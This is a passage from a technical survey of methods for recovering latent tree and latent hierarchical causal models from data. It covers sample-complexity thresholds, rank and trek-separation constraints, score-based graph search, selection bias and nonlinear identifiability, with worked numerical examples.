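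### Building the tree level by level

Mossel's proof recovers the tree in rounds:

1. Use short distances between leaves to recover the lowest few levels.
2. In each sample, estimate the states of the hidden variables at the top of those levels by taking a majority vote of the leaves below them.
3. Treat the estimates as new leaves and start again.

This works only if errors don't build up from one round to the next. Take $\rho=0.9$, a flip probability of 5%, and let each vote combine four variables two levels down, with ties broken at random. If each of the four is itself an estimate that correlates with the true state at $\eta$, the result correlates with the true state two levels up at

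$$\tfrac12\,\rho^2\eta\,(3-\rho^2\eta^2).$$

$\eta$ starts at 1 for the real leaves, drops to 0.89 after one round, 0.85 after two and 0.83 after three, and never falls below 0.81. The estimates for two hidden variables with the same parent therefore correlate at 0.53 or more, however high in the tree they are. A leaf 20 levels below a hidden variable correlates with it at only 0.12.

Each round therefore only has to measure moderately strong correlations. There are at most $p^2$ of them, so the argument for shallow trees again gives order $\log p$ samples. Votes over two levels work when edge correlations are above 0.816. Closer to the threshold, each vote has to cover more levels.

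The rounds are harder to keep separate in an unbalanced tree. In *Evolutionary Trees and the Ising Model on the Bethe Lattice*, Daskalakis, Mossel and Roch grow many small subtrees from local information without letting them overlap, because overlapping subtrees would give estimates with correlated errors. Their method also votes in stages rather than counting all the leaves at once. If edges differ in strength, a simple majority of all the leaves can become no better than a guess, but the staged vote remains accurate even when the edge strengths are unknown.

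Their theorem also assumes that every hidden variable has exactly three neighbours, that the flip probabilities are bounded away from both zero and the threshold, and that all edge lengths are multiples of some number $\Delta$. The sample size grows as $1/\Delta^2$, so halving $\Delta$ can quadruple the data required. The proof uses the assumption about multiples of $\Delta$, but edge lengths in real trees need not satisfy it. Mossel's theorem for balanced trees does not require this assumption. Clancy, Lyu and Roch (2025) also avoid it in *Sample Complexity of Branch-length Estimation by Maximum Likelihood*, but they assume that the tree is already known. Their bound is the ratio of a constant to the typical flip probability, raised to the power $D+8$, where $D$ is the tree's diameter. If that ratio were only 10 and the diameter were 20, the bound would be $10^{28}$ records.

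### Ordinary methods below the threshold

The voting algorithm uses whole samples, and there is a plausible argument that methods based on pairwise distances must do worse. If each distance is known only up to its own separate error, two trees that agree in their lower half and differ in their upper half cannot be told apart until the number of samples reaches a power of $p$.

Roch (2011), in *Phase Transition in Distance-Based Phylogeny Reconstruction*, showed that this argument overlooks how the errors are related. For binary symmetric variables, average the estimated correlations between all leaves in a group $A$ and all leaves in a group $B$:

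$$\frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{a\in A,\,b\in B}\hat r_{ab}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bar x_A^{(n)}\,\bar x_B^{(n)},$$

where $\bar x_A^{(n)}$ is the average of the leaves of $A$ in sample $n$. The right side is what one would calculate after using each group's average to estimate a hidden state. Averaging distances therefore reconstructs the hidden states implicitly, and Roch's distance method needs only order $\log p$ samples below the threshold, again with edge lengths on a grid.

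Maximum likelihood has the same guarantee. Roch and Sly improved the best bound on its sample size from exponential in $p$ to polynomial in $p$ in general, and to order $\log p$ below the threshold, by proving that the more two trees differ, the easier it is to tell their data apart. This helps explain why likelihood programs do well even though finding the best tree is NP-hard in the worst case. With enough data generated by a tree, the faster algorithms find the true tree, which is then very likely to be the maximum-likelihood tree too.

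Less is known when the variables have more than two states. For the symmetric model of DNA, the Kesten–Stigum threshold is a 22% chance of change per edge, but it is not settled whether the required sample size jumps exactly there. Mossel, Roch and Sly (2010) proved in *On the inference of large phylogenies with long branches* that when the number of states is large, order $\log p$ samples can be enough even beyond the Kesten–Stigum threshold. But once no method can estimate the root's state from the leaves, the number of samples must grow as a power of $p$.

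Topic hierarchies can branch more widely than species trees, which lets them tolerate weaker correlations. If every hidden variable has at least $b$ children, Mossel's condition becomes $b\rho^2>1$. An edge correlation of 0.5, like the one between $h$ and $g$, is too weak for a deep binary tree but strong enough if each topic has five subtopics. With ten subtopics, 0.32 is enough. A wide, shallow hierarchy of concepts should therefore need much less data than a deep binary one, although word counts don't follow the symmetric model used in these proofs.

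### Learning the distribution instead of the tree

All of these results assume that no edge is too weak or too strong. Without such limits, recovering the exact tree can require arbitrarily many samples, because an edge correlation can be arbitrarily close to 1. Learning only the distribution of the observed variables avoids this problem, since an edge that is hard to detect has little effect on that distribution.

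The usual measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Choo, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Testing Latent-Tree Ising Models Efficiently*, give polynomial-time algorithms for binary symmetric trees with any edge correlations at all. To come within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, they need

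$$N=O\!\left(\frac{p^4\log(p/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\ \text{if the tree is known},\qquad N=O\!\left(\frac{p^{14}\log(p/\delta)}{\varepsilon^6}\right)\ \text{if it is not.}$$

If computing time is ignored, about $p/\varepsilon^2$ samples are necessary and sufficient in both cases, up to logarithmic factors. For ten variables and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the three figures without constants and logarithms are a million, $10^{20}$ and a thousand. The result for unknown trees therefore mainly proves that a polynomial bound is possible. It still improves greatly on the only earlier polynomial-time algorithm without limits on the edges, whose analysis implied at least $p^{89}/\varepsilon^{18}$ samples, though that algorithm also covered asymmetric binary trees.

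### From pairs of leaves to the whole distribution

The algorithms estimate only the correlations between pairs of leaves, so the proof has to show that small errors in the pairs cause only a small error in the joint distribution. In a binary symmetric tree, the pairs determine everything. For the four leaves of the running example,

$$P(x)=\tfrac1{16}\Big(1+\sum_{i<j}r_{ij}\,x_ix_j+r_{12}\,r_{34}\,x_1x_2x_3x_4\Big).$$

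The last term uses the correct pairing, because its two paths share no edge. Larger trees have one such term for every even-sized set of leaves.

Now change $r_{12}$ by $\varepsilon$ and leave the other correlations alone. The probability of each outcome changes by

$$\tfrac{\varepsilon}{16}\,\big|x_1x_2\,(1+r_{34}\,x_3x_4)\big|=\varepsilon\cdot\tfrac14\cdot P(x_3,x_4).$$

Apart from the factor $\varepsilon$, this is the probability of the same outcome in a model where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent coin flips. Those probabilities add up to one, so the changes add up to exactly $\varepsilon$, even though the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of leaves. The same holds for larger trees, where the path between the two leaves is cut in the comparison model.

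There are about $p^2/2$ pairs to change. Changing them one at a time can pass through sets of correlations that no tree produces, so the proof needs extra work. It shows that if two models share a tree and all their leaf correlations agree to within $\varepsilon$, their total variation distance is at most $2p^2\varepsilon$.

For a known tree, the algorithm uses linear programming to find edge lengths whose sums along each path match the estimated leaf distances to within the sampling error, and then chooses the edge signs. The estimated correlations are all simultaneously accurate to within about $\sqrt{\log(p/\delta)/N}$. Multiplying this by $p^2$ and setting the product equal to the target error $\varepsilon$ gives $N$ of order $p^4\log(p/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$.

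If two models have different trees but similar correlations, the trees can differ only on quartets whose three products are nearly equal. For four leaves, switching to a wrong pairing replaces $r_{12}r_{34}$ in the last term with a nearly equal product. Choo and colleagues turn one tree into the other by moving leaves and then whole subtrees along paths, and add up the small changes from every quartet whose pairing switches. This gives a total variation distance of at most order $Dp^5\varepsilon$.

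Given that bound and unlimited computing time, one could try every tree and keep one that fits, using order $D^2p^{10}\log(p/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The remaining samples are needed because the algorithm has to find a tree quickly. The actual algorithm first builds a forest, leaving out connections that the data can't resolve, and then fits each tree in the forest separately.

It was an open problem in 2023 whether a fast algorithm must need more data than a slow one, and the gap does not appear to have narrowed since. Daskalakis, Kandiros and Yao (2025), in *Estimating Ising Models in Total Variation Distance*, obtain much better bounds for several classes of binary models, some of them optimal, but only when every variable is observed. The large powers of $p$ appear only when some variables are hidden. For fully observed binary trees, efficient algorithms already reach the optimal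 order of $p\log p/\varepsilon^2$ samples, as *Optimal estimation of Gaussian (poly)trees* (2024) notes.

### Corrupted samples

The discussion so far assumes that every sample comes from the model, but one bad record can ruin a correlation estimate. If 1,000 records of two standardized variables include one in which both values are 60, that record alone adds 3.6 to the estimated covariance, even though the true covariance is at most 1.

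Zhang and Tan allow an adversary to change a limited number of entries for each variable, in any records and by any amount. To estimate the covariance of two variables, they multiply the variables' values in each record, discard a fixed number of products with the largest absolute values, and average the rest. They then calculate distances as usual and run recursive grouping, Chow–Liu grouping or either version of neighbor joining.

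A corrupted product can survive only if it is no larger than some of the genuine ones, which limits how far it can shift the average. For Gaussian data, the largest genuine products are of order $\log N$, so $c$ corrupted records can shift the average by about $c\log N/N$. This shift stays below the ordinary sampling error of $1/\sqrt N$ if $c$ is at most about $\sqrt N/\log N$. Zhang and Tan prove that all four algorithms can tolerate this many corruptions.

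That is a small share of the data, about 11 corruptions in 10,000 samples and 72 in a million, ignoring constants. The analyst must also decide in advance how many products to discard. Discarding too many removes genuine large values and pulls the correlations towards zero.

Zhang and Tan tested the methods on a hidden Markov model with a diameter of 80, using data with 100 corruptions. Two kinds of corruption added large random noise, and a third replaced entries with values from another hidden Markov model of the same shape. The trimmed versions recovered the tree more accurately than the originals, and trimmed Chow–Liu grouping did best.

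Ordinary measurement noise does less harm. *Robust estimation of tree structured models* points out that if every value has its own independent error, the data still come from a latent tree. The errors only weaken the edges at the leaves. Halving the correlation on every leaf edge divides the correlation between any two leaves by four, so it takes about 16 times as many samples to measure weak correlations with the same relative accuracy. The noise does not change the Kesten–Stigum threshold, because the threshold depends on the edges between hidden variables.

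## Rank constraints for hierarchies that are not trees

In a latent hierarchy, a word such as "program" can belong to two topics, so correlations no longer multiply, and distances no longer add, along a single path. But the number of variables separating two groups still limits the rank of the table of covariances between them. The rank is at most one with one separating variable (the tetrad constraint) and at most two with two, however large the groups are.

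This is true of linear models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent noise. Edges point from parent to child, and most researchers who use these models interpret each edge as a causal effect.

### Counting the variables between two groups

Suppose $L_1$ and $L_2$ are independent Gaussian hidden variables with variance one, and six observed variables depend on them:

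$$X_1=L_1+e_1,\qquad X_2=L_2+e_2,\qquad X_3=L_1+L_2+e_3,$$
$$X_4=L_1+e_4,\qquad X_5=L_2+e_5,\qquad X_6=L_1-L_2+e_6.$$

No latent tree can produce these data, because $X_3$ correlates with both $X_1$ and $X_2$, which don't correlate with each other. The covariances of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ with $X_4$, $X_5$ and $X_6$ are

$$\Sigma_{AB}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&-1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The third row is the sum of the first two, so the determinant is zero. But all nine two-by-two determinants in the table are 1 or −1, so every tetrad constraint between the two groups fails. The rank is therefore two, the number of hidden variables between the groups. The noise terms don't contribute to the table because each affects only one observed variable.

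Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma (2010), in *Trek Separation for Gaussian Graphical Models*, proved the general rule. A trek is a pair of directed paths that start at the same variable and end at one variable in each group. The covariance of two variables is a sum over all the treks between them, where each trek contributes the product of its edge weights and the noise variance of its starting point. Two sets of variables, $C$ and $D$, trek-separate group $A$ from group $B$ if every trek meets $C$ on its path down to $A$ or $D$ on its path down to $B$. Then

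$$\operatorname{rank}\Sigma_{AB}=\min\big(|C|+|D|\big)$$

over all such pairs of sets, except at special parameter values where the rank is lower.

The proof expands a $k\times k$ determinant into systems of $k$ treks. The determinant is zero for all parameter values exactly when, in every such system, two treks share a variable on the same side. Menger's theorem equates the largest number of paths that share no nodes with the smallest number of nodes that block every path, so the proof can count separating variables instead of treks.

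The rank usually equals the number of variables one would have to know to make the groups independent. One exception is a graph that Sullivant and colleagues call a spider. In this graph, a hidden variable $c$ points to all the variables in both groups, a second hidden variable points to $c$ and to group $A$, and a third points to $c$ and to group $B$. Every trek between the groups passes through $c$, but some do so only on the way down to $A$ and others only on the way down to $B$. Because $c$ must therefore be in both $C$ and $D$, it counts twice and the rank is two.

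The rank also doesn't determine which hidden variables produced the covariances. In the six-variable example, let $M_1=(L_1+L_2)/\sqrt2$ and $M_2=(L_1-L_2)/\sqrt2$. These are also independent and produce the same covariances, but now $X_3$ depends only on $M_1$ and $X_6$ only on $M_2$, while the other four variables have two parents. For similar reasons, *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) warns that splitting a covariance matrix into hidden factors need not identify the causal structure. Extra assumptions about the graph can remove the ambiguity. If every hidden variable must have at least two children that have no other parent, only the original graph qualifies, since $L_1$ has $X_1$ and $X_4$, and $L_2$ has $X_2$ and $X_5$.

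Ranks don't capture all the information in a covariance matrix. *Nested Covariance Determinants and Restricted Trek Separation in Gaussian Graphical Models* (Drton, Robeva and Weihs, 2018) gives examples of linear graphs that impose on the covariances further equations that trek separation misses.

### Testing the rank

When the covariances are estimated, we must test whether the table is close enough to one of lower rank. The usual test uses canonical correlations. The first, $\alpha_1$, is the highest correlation between any weighted sum of the variables in group $A$ and any weighted sum of those in group $B$. The second is the highest correlation between two such sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The number of nonzero canonical correlations equals the table's rank.

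To test whether the rank is at most $r$ for groups of $a$ and $b$ variables, one computes

$$-\Big(N-\frac{a+b+3}{2}\Big)\sum_{i=r+1}^{\min(a,b)}\log(1-\alpha_i^2).$$

If the rank is $r$, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(a-r)(b-r)$ degrees of freedom. The sum leaves out the first $r$ correlations because a rank of $r$ does not limit how large they can be.

If all the noise terms in the example have variance one, the canonical correlations are 0.61, 0.61 and 0. With 1,000 samples, the statistic for rank one is about 468, far above the 5% cut-off of 9.5, so rank one is rejected. Rank two is rejected only if the estimated third canonical correlation exceeds 0.06. With 100 samples that limit rises to 0.20, so the test would often miss a weak third connection between the groups. Small samples therefore tend to lead to models with too few hidden variables.

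### Clusters with one hidden parent

The earliest of these methods use only tetrads. If three observed variables have the same single parent, they form a star with any fourth variable, and all three products of correlations are equal. A variable with a second parent usually breaks some of these equalities. Silva and colleagues (2006) and Kummerfeld and Ramsey (2016) tested for these equalities to sort observed variables into clusters, each with one hidden parent.

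The hidden parents themselves need not form a tree. Suppose $X_1$ measures $L_1$, $X_2$ and $X_2'$ both measure $L_2$, and $X_3$ measures $L_3$. Apart from factors for the quality of each measurement, the covariances of $X_1$ and $X_2$ with $X_2'$ and $X_3$ are

$$\begin{pmatrix}\rho_{12}&\rho_{13}\\1&\rho_{23}\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\rho_{12}$ is the correlation between $L_1$ and $L_2$. The determinant is $\rho_{12}\rho_{23}-\rho_{13}$, which is zero exactly when $L_1$ and $L_3$ are uncorrelated given $L_2$. An analyst can therefore test for an independence among three hidden variables using four questionnaire answers. Repeating this for other sets of hidden variables shows which of them are directly connected.

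These methods assume that each observed variable has only one hidden parent and that each hidden variable has at least three observed children. The first assumption excludes words with more than one parent topic, such as "program", and the second excludes general topics whose children are all narrower topics.

### Hidden parents in groups

Huang, Low and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints*, drop both assumptions. Only the lowest variables are observed, and any variable may have several hidden parents. The unit of their method is the atomic cover, a set of $k$ hidden variables that meets three conditions:

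1. It has at least $k+1$ pure children, which are variables whose parents are exactly the members of the set. The children may be hidden, and they count only if they can't be explained by fewer parents.
2. It has at least $k+1$ further neighbours.
3. It doesn't split into smaller sets that account for the same children and satisfy the first two conditions.

A table with $k$ rows has rank at most $k$ under any model, so a rank of $k$ is evidence of $k$ hidden variables only if both groups have at least $k+1$ members. For $k=1$, this means two pure children and two further neighbours, so without the tree assumption a lone hidden variable needs four neighbours instead of three. The running example fails this condition because $h$ and $g$ have only three neighbours each.

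The algorithm has three phases. The first works upward from the observed variables, much like recursive grouping. It starts with $k=1$ and looks for groups of $k+1$ variables whose covariance matrix with all the other variables has rank at most $k$. It puts $k$ hidden parents above each group it finds, merges overlapping groups, and returns to $k=1$. If it finds no groups, it raises $k$ by one. To test a hidden variable, the algorithm substitutes the observed variables below it, which give a covariance matrix of the same rank under the method's assumptions.

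One of the paper's examples has sixteen observed and ten hidden variables. The algorithm first looks for single parents and finds two, whose children are $X_1$ to $X_5$. When it finds no more, it looks for pairs of parents and places the other eleven observed variables under three pairs, one of which includes a parent it had already found. It then looks for single parents again, one level higher.

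This greedy order can produce false groups even when every rank is exact. In another example, $X_9$, $X_{10}$ and $X_{11}$ have three different parents, but their covariances with the remaining variables have rank two, so the first phase gives them two shared parents. To correct such mistakes, the second phase removes each group of hidden variables in turn, along with its parents, and repeats the search among the group's children, siblings and grandparents. Recursive grouping, by contrast, could never split a family once it had formed one. Huang, Low and colleagues prove that the second phase repairs all the false groups if the ranks are exact, but the proof doesn't cover false groups that come from sampling error.

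The first two phases treat the children of a group as unrelated once the group is known. The third phase checks this by splitting the group's children between the two sides of a table, as $X_2$ and $X_2'$ were split above. This split is why a group between two others may need $2k$ additional neighbours. If the rank shows that the group separates two of its children, the algorithm removes the edge between them.

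The third phase can also determine the direction of some edges. Suppose $L_1$ separates $L_2$ from $L_3$, and $L_2$ and $L_3$ each share an edge with $L_4$. If $L_4$ is their common effect, adding it to either side of the table raises the rank from one to two. If $L_4$ lay on a path from one to the other, $L_1$ could not have separated them. Data from a latent tree don't determine the direction of any edge, so in this respect data from a hierarchy with several parents per variable can be more informative.

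### What the ranks leave open

Even with unlimited data, the method recovers an equivalence class of graphs rather than a single graph. The graphs in the class have the same edges between groups and the same common effects, but other arrows may point either way. Within a group, ranks can't determine which member is the parent of which child, so the algorithm connects every member to every pure child.

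The algorithm can also lose whole levels. It merges a group with its parents if the group is the same size as its parent group and its pure children or its siblings form a single group. The lost level is like a hidden node with two neighbours in a tree. The output therefore has the fewest levels that fit the ranks, and the true hierarchy may have more.

Huang, Low and colleagues tested the algorithm on Gaussian data from several hierarchies. With 2,000 samples it found 70% of the clusters of observed variables, and with 10,000 it found 86%. When clusters of hidden variables also count, the figures are 60% and 73%. The tetrad method of Kummerfeld and Ramsey found at most 29% of the observed clusters, and Chow–Liu grouping found none.

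Chow–Liu grouping did almost as badly on trees, where it should do well, partly because one misplaced variable makes a whole cluster wrong under this measure. The edge weights may also matter, since they ranged up to 5 in size, with noise variances between 1 and 5. An edge of weight 4 between a root with variance 3 and a child with noise variance 3 has a correlation of 0.97, and Choi and colleagues merged hidden variables with their neighbours when the correlation was above 0.9. These simulations therefore support the rank method more strongly than they count against methods for trees.

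### Non-Gaussian noise and observed causes

If the noise isn't Gaussian, two variables can be uncorrelated but still dependent, and this can reveal the direction of an arrow. Xie and colleagues used this in a 2020 method based on their generalized independent noise condition.

Suppose $L_2=bL_1+n$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ measure $L_1$ and $X_3$ and $X_4$ measure $L_2$, all with weight one. The difference $X_3-bX_1$ cancels $L_1$ and leaves only noise, so it is independent of $X_2$. One can also choose $c$ so that $X_1-cX_3$ is uncorrelated with $X_4$, but for non-Gaussian data $X_1-cX_3$ and $X_4$ generally remain dependent. Because of this asymmetry, the arrow must point from $L_1$ to $L_2$. With Gaussian data, $X_1-cX_3$ is also independent of $X_4$, so the direction stays unknown.

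The condition also allows several hidden parents, but a group of $k$ hidden variables needs at least $2k$ observed children. A 2022 version handles deeper hierarchies but allows each variable only one parent. In simulations by Huang, Low and colleagues with uniform noise, the 2020 method found 95% or more of the observed clusters in trees when given at least 5,000 samples, but only about half in general hierarchies.

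*A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lets observed variables have children, including hidden ones. An atomic cover may then contain observed members. If $t$ of its $k$ members are observed, it needs only $k+1-t$ pure children and the same number of other neighbours, because the analyst has data on the observed members. The paper's algorithm, RLCD, first looks for conditional independences among the observed variables and then for ranks lower than those independences can explain, which are evidence of hidden variables. If there are no hidden variables, it returns the same graph as PC, a standard algorithm based on conditional independence. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses RLCD to find the hidden variables behind questionnaire answers, which a language model then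 names.

### Scoring whole graphs

A method that uses rank tests may run hundreds of them. With sixteen observed variables, there are 120 pairs to test for one hidden parent and 560 triples to test for two. If 100 independent tests each have a 5% chance of error, the chance that all are right is 0.6%. Each mistake also changes which tests come next. Scoring whole graphs by their fit to the data avoids this chain of decisions.

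In *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models*, Ng, Dong and colleagues (2024) list every graph that satisfies the structural assumptions and choose the one with the best BIC. The BIC penalty needs a correct parameter count, and Zhang and Kočka had shown that counting parameters is a problem for latent trees. Here, some parameters are redundant because hidden variables can be rotated without changing the model's fit. If $k$ hidden variables have the same parents and the same children, with at least $k$ parents or at least $k$ children, then $k(k-1)/2$ parameters are redundant. By this count, a graph with two such pairs of hidden variables has 44 effective parameters instead of 46. Ng and colleagues proved that the corrected count is never too low and found it exact in 10,000 simulated examples, but they did not prove that BIC itself is consistent for these models.

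On simulated hierarchies with 100 samples, the exact search had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.57 for the method of Huang, Low and colleagues. The F1 score is one if the estimated graph has all the true edges and no others. With 10,000 samples, the scores were 0.98 and 0.88, so the advantage was larger with fewer samples, when individual tests are less reliable.

The drawback is the number of candidate graphs. In *Score-Based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Causal Models*, Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025) count more than $3\times10^8$ for ten observed variables in the class they study, and $2\times10^{13}$ for eleven. Their alternative, LGES, starts with half as many hidden variables as observed ones and connects each hidden variable to every other hidden variable and every observed one. It then deletes edges as long as the likelihood stays within a small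 tolerance of its previous value. The first phase of deletions determines which observed variables belong to which hidden ones, and the second removes edges among the hidden variables.

For seven observed variables, LGES took 14 seconds and had an F1 score of 0.88, while the exact search took 1.5 hours and had an F1 score of 0.89. For eight, the exact search took more than 100 hours.

Dong and colleagues also compared LGES with three methods based on tests, using graphs with an average of 20 variables, five of them hidden. The table gives the F1 scores.

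| Samples | LGES | Tetrad clustering | Non-Gaussian method | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

RLCD nearly catches up by 1,000 samples, which fits the explanation that weak tests cause its errors at smaller sample sizes. At 100 samples, tetrad clustering and LGES are tied on a second measure, the number of corrections the graph needs. All the graphs satisfied LGES's assumptions, which gave it an advantage.

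LGES requires every group of $k$ hidden variables to have at least $2k$ observed children of its own, so every hidden variable must be a direct parent of observed variables. It can recover complicated relations among hidden variables, but its guarantee doesn't cover a hidden variable whose children are all hidden, such as a general topic that has only other topics below it. For deep hierarchies, the choice is still between rank tests and an exact search that is practical only for small problems.

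### Selection that looks like a hidden cause

All of these methods assume that the records are a random sample. Survey records often are not, because people with certain traits are more willing to answer. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Dai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of selection can produce patterns in the data that look like the effect of a hidden variable.

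They take four independent variables, form the sum $Y=X_1-2X_2+3X_3-4X_4$, and keep only the records in which $Y$ is between 3 and 10. If each variable has variance one, $Y$ has variance 30 before selection and about 3.5 after it. Within the selected records, the covariance of two different variables is

$$\operatorname{cov}(X_i,X_j)=-c\,\beta_i\beta_j,\qquad c=\frac{1}{30}\Big(1-\frac{3.5}{30}\Big)\approx0.029,$$

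where the $\beta$s are the weights in the sum. $X_3$ and $X_4$ now have a covariance of 0.35. Because every covariance is a product of one number per variable, all three tetrad constraints hold, just as they would under a single hidden cause.

However, the signs differ, because the product of the three pairwise covariances among any three variables is negative, which no latent tree can produce. Keeping only people whose $Y$ lies in an interval always reduces the spread of $Y$, so this check works for any interval. If the survey instead kept only people with extreme values of $Y$, the spread could grow. In that case $c$ would be negative, and the signs would also match those produced by a hidden cause.

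Dai and colleagues extend the trek rule to selection on any number of weighted sums, with or without noise. One adds the selection variables to the graph, includes them in both groups, finds the smallest separating sets as before, and subtracts the number of selection variables from the sets' total size. In the example, $Y$ has to be in both separating sets, so the rank is $2-1=1$. In some larger graphs, selection produces ranks that no graph without selection could produce, so one can tell the two explanations apart. No one has yet characterized all the graphs for which this is possible.

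The rank test for independence among hidden variables remains valid after selection when each cluster has one hidden parent. In simulations with 5 to 20 hidden variables, a method that uses this test recovered their relations better than three standard methods, and the difference grew with the number of variables. But Dai and colleagues supplied the method with the list of observed variables belonging to each hidden variable, and gave the other methods only one observed variable per hidden variable. The results are therefore better evidence for the theory than for how well the method would work on a survey whose clusters are unknown.

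### When the assumptions fail

Rank faithfulness is the assumption that every low rank in the data comes from the graph and not from a coincidence among the parameters. The six-variable example violates it because $X_3$ and $X_6$ share both of their parents, but their covariance is $1\times1+1\times(-1)=0$, as if they were unrelated.

Researchers usually defend the assumption by noting that exact cancellations have probability zero if the parameters come from a continuous distribution. In a finite sample, near-cancellations cause the same problem. If the weight of $-1$ in $X_6$ were $-0.9$ instead, its correlation with $X_3$ would be 0.03, about one standard error with 1,000 samples, and most tests would accept it as zero. The more paths between two variables, the more chances their contributions have to cancel, so cancellation is a greater concern for dense hierarchies than for trees.

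The need for pure children is easier to meet in some fields than in others. Dong and colleagues point out that researchers can collect more measurements when a hidden variable has too few observed children. A psychologist can write more questions about one trait, but someone studying text has to use the words already there. Many of those words are connected to several topics, in different combinations.

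Two papers from 2025 weaken such requirements or limit the harm when the requirements are not met. *Recovery of Causal Graph Involving Latent Variables via Homologous Surrogates* replaces pure children with variables that may have a wider range of parents. Its weaker assumption is enough to find each variable's ancestors, and a stronger one is enough to identify the parents exactly. *Efficient and Trustworthy Causal Discovery with Latent Variables and Complex Relations* describes a polynomial-time algorithm that can report an error, instead of returning a wrong graph, when its assumption is invalid.

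Linearity is the hardest assumption to give up. Non-Gaussian noise does little harm, since the trek rule concerns only covariances, and LGES scored 0.79 with uniform noise and 1,000 samples. Its score fell to 0.71 when every variable passed through a function with a slight bend at zero. Stronger curvature can change the rank itself. Suppose a single Gaussian variable $h$ with variance one has four children, where $X_1$ and $X_3$ equal $h$ plus noise and $X_2$ and $X_4$ equal $h^2$ plus noise. The covariances of $X_1$ and $X_2$ with $X_3$ and $X_4$ are

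$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank two, so a linear method would count two hidden variables where there is one. *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (2026) addresses this by taking the rank of a table of second derivatives of the log-density in place of the covariances.

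## Hierarchies with nonlinear links

When $X_2$ and $X_4$ measured $h^2$ instead of $h$, covariance rank counted two hidden variables instead of one. The same mistake can occur even when every link is an increasing function. If $X_2$ and $X_4$ equal $h^3$ plus noise, while $X_1$ and $X_3$ still equal $h$ plus noise, the table of covariances becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\3&15\end{pmatrix},$$

and the determinant is 6 instead of zero. The rank is two because $h^3$ is the sum of $3h$ and $h^3-3h$, and the second part is uncorrelated with $h$. Each new shape of curve can raise the rank further. If each group contained measurements of the first ten powers of $h$, the rank would be ten.

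Researchers have proposed several replacements for covariance rank, but all of them need assumptions that limit the noise, the nonlinear links or the shape of the hierarchy.

### Recovering the hidden variables themselves

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models*, allow a wide range of smooth links but require every hidden variable and every noise term to be a differentiable function of the observed variables. The four-leaf running example fails this requirement because it has six independent sources of variation, two for the hidden variables and four for the leaves, which can't all be differentiable functions of four observed variables. The requirement is more plausible for images, where thousands of pixels may depend on a few hidden factors. *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* argues that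 the requirement often fails when each measured variable has its own noise.

Kong and colleagues also require each hidden variable to have at least two pure children, and they rule out directed paths between variables that share a parent. The links must be nonlinear enough that a hidden variable's effect changes across its range, so the theorem does not cover linear models.

The method starts from a model with two groups of data,

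$$v_1=g_1(z,s_1),\qquad v_2=g_2(z,s_2),$$

where $z$ affects both groups and $s_1$ is independent noise that affects only the first. Kong and colleagues prove that if a fitted model of this form matches the joint distribution of $v_1$ and $v_2$, its estimate of $z$ is an invertible function of the true $z$. Now let $v_1$ be one observed variable and $v_2$ all the others. Whatever $v_1$ shares with the others comes through its parents, so the estimate contains exactly the information in those parents.

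A neural network encodes the data into $z$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and two other networks reconstruct $v_1$ and $v_2$. Repeating this for every observed variable gives an estimate of each variable's parents. If two variables have the same single parent, their estimates predict each other. If a variable has two parents, its estimate predicts those from the pure children of either parent, but neither of those estimates can predict it. The algorithm uses this asymmetry to find shared children. It then treats the estimated parents as data and repeats the process one level higher. It replaces a group of children with their parents only once all the children are in the working set, because otherwise the set would contain both a variable and its descendant.

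With unlimited data and perfect fits, the method recovers the whole graph, including the direction of every edge. In a simulated hierarchy with five observed variables, Kong and colleagues measured the share of variation in the estimate from one variable that the estimate from another could predict. This share was about 0.85 for variables with the same single parent and 0.53 to 0.57 for those with different parents. The estimate from $X_3$, which had two parents, predicted 0.86 to 0.90 of the variation in the other estimates, but they predicted only 0.52 to 0.55 of the variation in it. A threshold of 0.6 separates these cases, but Kong and colleagues set the threshold separately for each experiment, and an analyst who doesn't know the true graph may not see such a clear gap.

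They also tested the two-group model alone, with hidden vectors of two or four components. The estimates accounted for 83% to 93% of the variation in the true hidden vector. Accuracy was reasonable with more than 5,000 samples and best with more than 10,000.

### What an invertible transformation leaves open

These guarantees identify the information in a hidden variable but not its scale. If $z$ is a single number, a continuous invertible function can stretch, compress or reverse it, but can't otherwise change the order of its values. Suppose $z$ measures how much a document is about computers. Once the analyst has decided which end means "more", they can use the estimate to rank documents. They can't use it to show that one document is halfway between two others, because $z^3$ would be an equally valid estimate with a different halfway point.

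If $z$ is a list of numbers, the estimate may also mix them. If a hidden node consists of an object's size and brightness, for example, the estimate could be their sum and difference, or any other pair of quantities from which one can calculate size and brightness. The estimated node contains the right information, but its individual coordinates may not correspond to concepts that people have words for. Kong and colleagues note that identifying the separate components generally takes further assumptions, such as data from several distributions or sparse connections.

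A high prediction score has the same limitation. Kong and colleagues use a flexible regression to compare estimates with the true variables, so the score would be high even if the estimate were a nonlinear mixture of the true components. A discrete hidden variable is less ambiguous, because an invertible function can only rename its states.

### Discrete concepts under continuous data

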